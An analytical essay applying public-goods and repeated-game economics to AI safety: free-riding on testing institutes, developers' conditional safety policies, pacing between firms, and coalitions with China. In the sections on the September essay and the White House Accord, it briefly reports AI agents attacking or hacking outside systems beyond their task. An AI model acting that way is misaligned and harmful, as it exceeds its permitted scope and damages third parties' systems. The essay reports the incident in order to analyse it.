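Suppose an actor values the total safety effort G at v × ln G, where v measures how much it cares about safety, and each unit it supplies lowers its payoff by 1. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. A small increase in effort is worth v/G per unit, so the actor adds effort until v/G falls to 1, which happens when G equals v.

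If a large actor has a v of 5, a middle one has 3 and two small ones have 1 each, the large actor wants a total of 5. At that level another unit is worth only 0.6 to the middle actor and 0.2 to each small one, less than the 1 it takes to supply, so the large actor supplies all 5 units. Together the four value another unit at 10/G, so the social optimum is 10.

| Actor | Net benefit if each acts separately | Net benefit if all split ten units in proportion to v | Net benefit if the large actor funds five units and all split five more |
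|---|---|---|---|
| Large (v = 5) | 3.0 (pays 5) | 6.5 (pays 5) | 4.0 (pays 7.5) |
| Middle (v = 3) | 4.8 (pays 0) | 3.9 (pays 3) | 5.4 (pays 1.5) |
| Each small one (v = 1) | 1.6 (pays 0) | 1.3 (pays 1) | 1.8 (pays 0.5) |

When each actor acts alone, the middle one ends up better off than the large one, although it cares less about safety. Splitting the whole cost in proportion to benefit would reach the optimum, but the middle and small actors would reject it because they would have to pay for five units they now get free. They would accept a deal in which the large actor keeps paying for those five and everyone shares the cost of the next five.

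The large actor would do better still if it could commit to contributing nothing. The middle actor would then supply 3 units, raising the large actor's net benefit from 3.0 to 5.5. But this threat is as hard to believe as the large household's threat in the lane example, because the large actor would gain by raising the total from 3 units to 5.

Real contributions are less lopsided than this, as Olson conceded. Suppose two actors have incomes of 18 and 12 and, as in the earlier example of group size, each actor's well-being is its private spending multiplied by the total amount of the good. The richer actor contributes 8, or 44% of its income. The poorer one still contributes 2, but that is only 17% of its income.

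Private benefits can reverse the pattern. If the middle actor gained an extra 0.5 from each unit it supplied itself, perhaps because its officials learned from the work, its net cost per unit would be only 0.5. It would then want a total of 6 units and pay for all of them, and the large actor would free-ride.

### NATO in the 1960s

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, tested the prediction on NATO, whose members all benefit when the alliance deters an attack. They ranked 14 members by gross national product and by the share of it that each spent on defence in 1964. The rankings had a statistically significant correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Differences in income per person did not explain the correlation.

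Here are seven of the 14 countries. The last column is each country's share of NATO's infrastructure costs divided by its national income, scaled so that the American figure is 1.

| Country | GNP in 1964 ($ billion) | Defence spending (% of GNP) | Infrastructure burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| West Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
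| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.9 |

With so few countries, a single one can change the result considerably. Leaving out the United States lowers the correlation to 0.36, and leaving out Portugal raises it to 0.73. Portugal spent heavily to fight an independence movement in Angola, which was unrelated to NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who quarrel and distrust one another may contribute more than allies who agree, since each then has its own reasons to keep an army.

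The infrastructure column is better evidence for the theory than the defence column. Each country paid the full cost of any soldiers it added, but the allies negotiated what percentage of the cost of common depots and pipelines each would pay. For infrastructure, the correlation with national income turned negative, at −0.54, so smaller countries tended to carry the heavier burden for their size. The contrast with defence can't be because large countries were more public-spirited, as the same countries paid for both. Private benefits probably contributed, since the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries.

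The study found that large countries also came closer than small ones to paying their full United Nations assessments. The results for foreign aid were mixed. One set of figures gave a correlation of 0.77 between national income and the share of it given in aid, while another gave 0.44, which was not quite statistically significant. Many donors were helping their own colonies or former colonies, so the benefit was again partly private to the donor.

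### How the pattern weakened

Later economists treated defence spending as buying several things at once. A nuclear deterrent protects every ally, while troops on a border mainly protect the country that posts them there. Small allies therefore have reasons of their own to spend. Economists who compared allies' defence burdens with their national incomes found little sign that small allies were exploiting large ones after 1967. A study of 1999 to 2010 by Todd Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu, which PoliSciData summarises, found that exposed borders and the risk of terrorism explained most allies' defence spending better than their wealth or population did. On a broader measure of contributions to security, however, richer allies began to carry poorer ones in 2004.

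How much small actors seem to free-ride also depends on how contributions are measured. According to Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, smaller allies did relatively well while the debate focused on members' practical contributions rather than their spending. Spending figures can also exaggerate free-riding because large countries have military aims of their own. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, notes that in 2014 the United States spent about 4% of its GDP on its military and most European members less than 2%. But American spending also paid for forces in Asia and the Middle East, so not all of it was a contribution to Europe's defence.

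### Public money for testing AI

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United States spends a smaller share of its GDP on its institute than Britain or Canada does, which is the opposite of the NATO pattern. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put funding for the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a loan. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

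| Country | GDP | Institute's yearly funding | Funding per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about $31 trillion | about $15 million | $0.50 |
| United Kingdom | about $4 trillion | almost $90 million | $22 |
| Canada | about $2.3 trillion | about $7 million | $3 |

Relative to GDP, Britain was spending more than 40 times as much as the United States. The gap would be even wider relative to AI investment, which is far larger in the United States.

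These budgets cover only part of what governments do. Congress also gave the center's parent agency at least $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Even with all of that counted, the United States would trail Britain in dollars, and by more as a share of GDP. Other countries are harder to compare because Japan, South Korea and Singapore host their institutes inside existing public bodies, the European Union's AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body, and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions.

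Funding may rise for both institutes, but the gap between them may grow. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million (about $161 million) for the British institute. That is more than ten times the American center's funding for the year, though Britain may spread it over several years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the American center. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. The think tank IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks assigned to it in the government's AI Action Plan.

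Americans benefit from what Britain spends on testing AI models. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had discovered and none from the American center. The American center had tested models too, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so they may help the US government but aren't much of a public good. By November the center had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

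Britain gets private benefits from its institute, which advises its ministers and works with its cyber-security agency, but these probably do not explain the whole gap. If both governments valued testing in proportion to GDP, Britain would pay for everything in the model above only if private benefits covered about 87% of its costs. It seems more likely that the American government gives testing much less weight than the stakes for its citizens would justify. The result resembles the case in which the large actor never pays and the middle one takes over, but supplies only 3 units where the large one would have supplied 5.

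The United States may also contribute in ways that don't appear in a testing budget. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed the release of GPT-5.6. Those decisions may have reduced the danger to other countries, and Britain had no power to make them because the developers were American. Transformer reports, however, that the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decisions.

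### Large developers and the firms that reuse their work

Olson's prediction fits firms better. Anthropic has released Petri, which uses AI agents to probe other models for misbehaviour, and Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining the inner workings of its Gemma models. A small developer can use both without paying or publishing anything in return. It could hardly have built both itself, and now that they exist, it has little reason to build its own versions.

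The large firms contribute partly out of self-interest. They need such tools for their own models, so giving away a copy costs them little, and outside researchers may improve it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting into the lab. The credits will presumably cost the two firms less than their face value, and scientists who get used to a model may later pay for it.

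Several laws deliberately put the burden on large developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. All of them must report serious safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act is similar under the amendments its sponsors agreed to. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and applies regardless of revenue, though the law allows small firms simpler ways to comply.

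Exempting small firms from some duties makes good economic sense. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that brings in $20 million. The public also loses little when a firm with few customers files no incident reports, because its reports would only add to a larger total.

The case is weaker where safety depends on the least careful developer. A small firm that publishes a dangerous model's weights can do as much harm as a large one, and it may not need much computing power if it distils a stronger model. Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can afford. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars but has nothing to sell yet counts as small under California's test. Far fewer models exceed the American threshold than the European one, so the choice of threshold determines whether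 a law covers a few leading developers or a much larger group.

### Small states that bear other countries' risks

Most of the risk from frontier AI comes from a few developers in two countries, and about four fifths of the world's people live in neither. Calling small states free-riders overlooks this, because it assumes that the danger has no particular source. To people outside those two countries, the large powers' safety spending looks more like a factory's spending on filters for its own chimney than like a gift.

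Suppose a large state gains 60 by racing, but racing also creates an expected loss of 40 for itself and 10 for each of ten small states. It races because its net gain is 20, even though the small states lose 100 in total. If it then spends 15 on safety measures that halve everyone's losses, it gains another 5 and the small states gain 50 without contributing. The small states are free-riding if we count only the safety measures, but they are still 50 worse off than if the large state had never raced.

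Small states also have little say in what the large state does. Transformer describes the decision on Mythos and Fable as the result of a struggle for influence among a few officials and business leaders close to the president. Foreign users had to accept it. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that small countries drift towards neutral or passive policies because even large sacrifices by them barely affect the outcome. A small state may therefore spend nothing on AI safety because it expects its spending to make little difference, rather than out of selfishness.

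One remedy is for small states to act together. In the example with the table, a union of the middle actor and the two small ones would have a v of 5, the same as the large actor's, and so as much reason to contribute. The union and the large actor could divide the total between them in any number of ways, but it would still be only 5, because neither would count the other's benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser recommended such a union for NATO's smaller members, and the European Union already does something similar when it sets rules for any developer that wants to sell to its 27 member states.

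### When a small actor can hold out for payment

In most alliances, the small members have a strong bargaining position. A large ally that carries out a threat to stop contributing loses more than a small one would, and it has less to gain, because even a successful threat would bring only a small contribution in return. It also can't easily exclude the small ally from the benefits.

A small state can sometimes avoid contributing, but it can get paid to cooperate only if the others need its cooperation and it would be better off refusing than cooperating for nothing. The Netherlands meets the first condition for controls on advanced chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Suppose joining such controls would cost a small state 8 in lost sales and bring it 3 in added safety. It will refuse unless somebody pays it at least 5. If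 its cooperation is worth 100 to the large powers, the payment could be anywhere between 5 and 100. If the added safety were worth 12 to the small state, its threat to refuse would be a bluff, because it would gain 4 by joining unpaid.

The price also depends on how many small states could do the job and how many are needed. If either of two states could do it, each would undercut the other until the price fell close to 5. If the controls needed ten such states, 50 would be enough to compensate them all, but each would know that the scheme would fail without it. If each held out for 12, the total would be 120, which is more than the controls are worth to the large powers, and the deal would collapse even though everyone could have gained from it.

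## Cooperation among a few leading firms and powers

A few leading developers may be able to hold back without anyone forcing them to, because they face one another repeatedly and each can respond to what the others did last time. Olson doubted that theory could determine what such an intermediate group would do. The theory of repeated games, developed mostly after he wrote, gives a partial answer by showing how much the members must care about the future and how quickly they must detect cheating for cooperation to last.

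### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. In each period, each firm gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, while a firm that races alone gets 5. The game has no fixed end, and each firm restrains itself until the other races, then races forever.

Let w be the weight that a firm gives to the next period relative to the current one. A firm that keeps to the arrangement gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − w) altogether. A cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later period. Cooperating is at least as good when

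3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. If the cheating stays hidden for two periods, the cheat gets 5 twice before its rival responds. The condition is then w² ≥ 0.5, so w must be at least 0.71. In general, if cheating pays for k periods before the rival responds, the condition is

w^k ≥ (c − a)/(c − d),

where a, c and d are the payoffs from mutual cooperation, cheating alone and mutual defection, as in Askell and colleagues' formula.

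Extra firms make cooperation harder. Suppose a cheat takes 2 from each rival, so that it gets 5 with one rival, 7 with two and 11 with four. The weight on the next period must then reach these levels:

| Firms | Cheating pays for one period | For two periods | For four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

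A patient firm in a stable industry would pass most of these tests. But w also depends on the chance that there will be a next period. If there is a 30% chance in each period that someone wins the AI race outright, w can't be above 0.7. Two or three firms could then cooperate if they responded to cheating after one period, but five couldn't, and even two couldn't if they took two periods to respond.

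The threat to race forever is more believable than the large household's threat to buy no lamps, because once everyone else is racing, each firm does best to race too. But carrying out the threat still hurts the firms that do it, so they will be tempted to stop. If the two firms went back to restraint after two periods of racing, the threat would deter cheating only if w were at least 0.62. If they went back after one, it wouldn't deter any firm that values the future less than the present. Firms may also mistake a rival's honest progress for cheating. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each period, cooperation would last 20 periods on average.

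### The smallest coalition that gains

In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many members of a group must cooperate for the cooperators to be better off than if nobody cooperated, even when everyone else free-rides. The number can be much smaller than the whole group.

Suppose that any of six developers can slow down, losing 10 by doing so, and that each slowdown makes all six safer by an amount worth 4 to each. A developer that slows down alone has a net loss of 6, and if two slow down, each has a net loss of 2. If three slow down, each has a net gain of 2, so three is the smallest viable coalition. The other three developers gain 12 each without slowing down.

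A coalition of exactly three can also hold together without penalties. If one member leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the member that left loses its gain of 2. Larger coalitions lack this protection. A member that leaves a coalition of four gets 12 without slowing down, instead of a net 6, because the remaining three still gain enough to continue. Three developers are therefore likely to end up slowing down, for a total gain of 42, half of the 84 that the group would gain if all six did.

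The coalition must be larger if outsiders take advantage of the slowdown to speed up. If this cancelled a quarter of the added safety, three members would receive only 9 each, and the coalition would need a fourth to make the effort worthwhile. Whether American developers alone would make a viable coalition therefore depends a good deal on how Chinese developers would respond.

### A model of pacing between two firms

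Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government making them. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which it can change at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for things like alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Two firms at the threshold avoid this risk by advancing at speed g.

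A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). If the rival's speed is fixed, racing instead of pacing makes a firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g) × α. These two quantities are the cutoffs in the model's main result.

For illustration, suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are above the threshold, the outcome depends on its size:

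- **Below 5% a year:** both firms prefer the race, danger included, so they can't sustain pacing.
- **Between 5% and 10%:** both would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does best to race too. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above 10%:** pacing is still an equilibrium, but permanent racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

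In the middle range, a firm can't get the better outcome just by slowing down. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival were willing to go slowly too after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety. Each firm's expectations of the other therefore matter as much as the danger, as in the stag hunt.

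The leader makes most of the sacrifice needed to reach joint pacing. In the pacing equilibrium, the lagging firm develops at full speed until it catches up, so the leader has to let its advantage disappear. The leader will do this only if capabilities aren't too far above the safety threshold. Otherwise, it would give up too much growth and be exposed to disaster for too long while it waited. Firms therefore have a better chance of pacing if they start early.

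Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold advanced at 80% of full speed in the illustration, the cutoffs would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because racing would bring less extra growth. But the threshold advances at the same speed whatever the two firms spend, so the model leaves out any temptation to free-ride on each other's safety research.

So far, each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model sees its rival's progress immediately, so a firm that cheats gains nothing before its rival responds. In practice, companies have stronger AI models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead that its rival can't undo. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. If firms in the illustration discount future profits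 at 12% a year, they can sustain it with a lag of up to about three years when the risk of disaster is 6% a year, but only a year and a half when the risk is 5.5%. If everything moved ten times as fast, as it might once AI automates AI research, the three-year limit would shrink to less than four months.

Firms can sustain pacing despite any lag when the danger is above the upper cutoff, but can't sustain it even without a lag when the danger is below the lower one. Monitoring therefore matters most for dangers between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

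### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Leading developers have written conditions about one another into their safety policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains its major February revision as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to follow them when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

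According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to pause, but kept all its existing protections and promised to match any rival's protections that work better and cost about the same. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The change may be smaller than it looks, since *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the announcement, notes that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

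In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework under which it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind likewise warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

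OpenAI's clause allows it to do less if a rival does less, while Anthropic's commits it to do more if its rivals do more. If every firm waits until it is confident in the others, a promise like Anthropic's may never take effect. OpenAI's clause is a weak deterrent, because a careless rival loses little when OpenAI makes an adjustment that barely raises the risk. The companies can compare published safeguards and risk reports, but they cannot see most of what happens during training. OpenAI's condition applies when a rival releases a system, which may be long after the rival has built its lead.

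Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had reached its policy's threshold for AI doubling the speed of AI progress. It based this on the models it expected to build, not on observations of existing ones. The policy recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make anyone, including groups backed by leading states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's unconditional plan is less demanding and includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of its models' behaviour and an external review of its risk reports. Its further promise to meet the industry-wide standard depends on its confidence in its rivals.

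### The July statement and the September essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By September, the number of signatories had risen to 1,386, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

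The statement was a request to the government and contained no promise about what the companies would do. A company that kept racing could lose some credibility with its staff, but it wouldn't be breaking an agreement.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that others know it, and so on. Common knowledge can change what firms do even without penalties. In the earlier stag hunt, for example, a firm would switch from racing to restraint if a public statement raised its confidence in its rival's restraint from 40% to 60%.

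Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to the task they had been given. An extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, he argued, if developers used it to advance alignment. His plan had three steps:

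1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

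Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. on 12 September, and by 7 p.m. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators.

The promise to admit evaluators is the easiest to check because rivals, and probably regulators, would notice at once if a company sent its evaluators away. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would report incidents and verify that the company was keeping its commitments. The promise to slow down is much harder to check because nobody had said what pace would be too fast. Anthropic later set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework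 on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Endorsing an essay commits a firm to very little, so the fact that four rivals agreed within a day is only weak evidence that they will hold back. Altman took a potentially more costly step at the same time when he announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But Basu reports that by the end of the month, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

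### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia put some commitments in writing on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

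The accord set no limit on speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it. It also created no new legal requirements, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its word would risk losing the president's goodwill, which matters because the administration can delay a model's release. The accord mentions possible future laws, but a law would be a poor punishment for cheating because it would also bind the companies that had kept their word.

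Rivals could find out fairly easily whether a company had appointed an auditor and a board committee, but they might not learn what the auditor discovered, because the reports go to the company's own board. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A rival relying on public information would have learned of those warnings months late.

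The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. These meetings could be the most useful part of the accord, since they give each company a chance to question the others and to respond if it doesn't like the answers. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### How much restraint the lead over China allows

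Even if the American companies kept every promise to one another, Chinese developers could catch up while those companies slowed down. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as accepting that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slow down by more than that lead allows, Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

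How much room this leaves depends on how the lead is measured. In the performance of released models, the United States leads China by a matter of months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the more important advantage is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. As AI takes over more research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel. On these figures, the United States could withdraw two thirds of its computing power from the race and still have three times China's total.

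That comparison is less comforting if China pools its computing power and the United States doesn't, one objection Parrack considers. If four American companies split a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only a little over twice China's total. Export controls on chips might also fail. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. Tighter chip controls might give American companies more time to be careful, but could also make China less willing to join a mutual slowdown.

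The two governments have taken a small step towards dealing with each other directly. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. Each side can see whether the other turns up and answers its messages. A government that stopped answering would lose the chance to explain its own accidents and to hear about the other's. In the repeated game, an incident channel could prevent false alarms that would end cooperation, but it wouldn't show either government how fast the other's developers were advancing.

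According to ABC News, Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He argues that neither side would lose much strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison is imperfect because countries can count missile silos by satellite but can't measure the capability of an unreleased model that way. Fudenberg and Koh's problem of hidden progress would therefore be worst under a speed limit, especially if neither country admitted the other's inspectors.

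### Antitrust law and the interests of incumbents

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" for this reason among others. The law makes some of the steps required by the repeated game risky for companies, such as agreeing on a common limit, telling one another about unreleased products and deciding together how to punish a breach.

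Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to measures that each company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, and Amodei proposed legislation along those lines in November (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

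Critics have good reason to look closely at a slowdown proposed by the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei gives the critics some support by promising in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

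Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests one way to distinguish a safety measure from protection for incumbents. In their pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower catches up. A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve the leader's advantage for longer, so a leader might want it even if AI weren't dangerous. The same is true of safety requirements that only large companies can afford. Such rules might still be worth having, but a leader's support is weak evidence of that.

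On the day of the September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would expose their proposal as "another bid for regulatory capture". This test is too harsh because, in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sincerely prefers mutual pacing will still race if it expects its rival to race.

Anthropic has since partly taken up the dare. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement on social media, because a company that stops releasing models gives up sales and lets rivals catch up with the models it has already released. But if Anthropic keeps improving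 its unreleased models, the pause will also widen the gap between the models it has and those its rivals can see. Rivals would then have to rely on the embedded evaluators to learn whether Anthropic was holding back or building a lead.

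## Disagreement about the size of the risk

A developer that keeps racing while a rival holds back may be leaving the burden of caution to that rival, or it may think the risk is small. Only the first is free-riding in the usual sense. Outsiders cannot easily tell the two cases apart, but each needs a different remedy.

### The same cost at two estimates of the danger

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two developers 100, and a safety measure costing 3 would halve the chance of it. A developer that puts the chance at 10% expects the measure to save it 5, so it adopts the measure. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1% expects to save only 0.05, so it doesn't. Adopting the measure is worthwhile only for a developer whose estimate is above 6%.

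If the worried developer is right, the other receives a benefit worth 5 without contributing, though it did not intend to free-ride. If the unworried developer is right, the worried one has wasted nearly all of the 3 it put in.

An offer to split the cost would distinguish a free-rider from a sincere disbeliever. A free-rider that privately accepts the 10% estimate gains 3.5 by paying half, so it will agree if it is convinced that the measure won't happen otherwise. A disbeliever would lose 1.45, so it refuses even when its rival pays too. Conditional promises can therefore win over only free-riders. Evidence of danger can win over disbelievers, but it won't change what free-riders do because they already accept the danger. A fine of more than 3 would work on both.

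A firm that doubts the risk can also change what a worried firm does. In the earlier illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that puts the risk of disaster at 7% a year would go slowly if its rival did, while a firm that puts it at 3% prefers to race. In the model, both firms have the same estimate, but if their estimates differed and each knew the other's, the firm at 7% would expect its rival to race and would do best to race too.

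In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), poor monitoring also leads to a war of attrition among firms that would stop only if their rivals did. Each firm holds out in the hope that the others will give way first. A firm that sees little danger can presumably hold out longer.

### Reasons to misstate a fear

Actors may also pretend to be less worried than they are. Suppose both developers privately accept the 10% estimate, and they split the measure's cost of 3 in proportion to the gain each claims. If both report their true gain of 5, each pays 1.5. If one claims a gain of only 1, the stated gains still exceed the cost, so the measure goes ahead and that developer pays 0.5. If both claim 1, the stated gains total less than the cost, so they drop the measure and each forgoes a net gain of 3.5.

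A company can also benefit from exaggerating the risk. Calling its product dangerous makes it sound powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than they hurt the company. Public statements that play the risk up or down are therefore weak evidence of what the speaker believes.

Even internal discussions can leave the motive unclear. According to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), OpenAI executives dismissed two employees' safety warnings, replying that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. The executives may have doubted the danger, or they may have thought it wasn't worth a delay.

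### How the most optimistic actor decides for everyone

In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one, a landowner named Thomas Austin who thought that a few "could do little harm". Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to describe a problem that arises even when all the actors want what is best for everyone. If any of them can carry out a project alone, and each judges its value with some error, the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic one thinks it worthwhile.

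Let V be the project's true value, which is negative if the project is harmful, and let F(d) be the probability that an actor's error is below d. The chance that one actor mistakes a harmful project for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V),

and the chance that at least one of N actors does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, the formula gives these results:

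| Actors able to go ahead | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

No actor in the table is selfish or biased, so extra developers can increase the danger through honest mistakes, in addition to any effect they have on competition.

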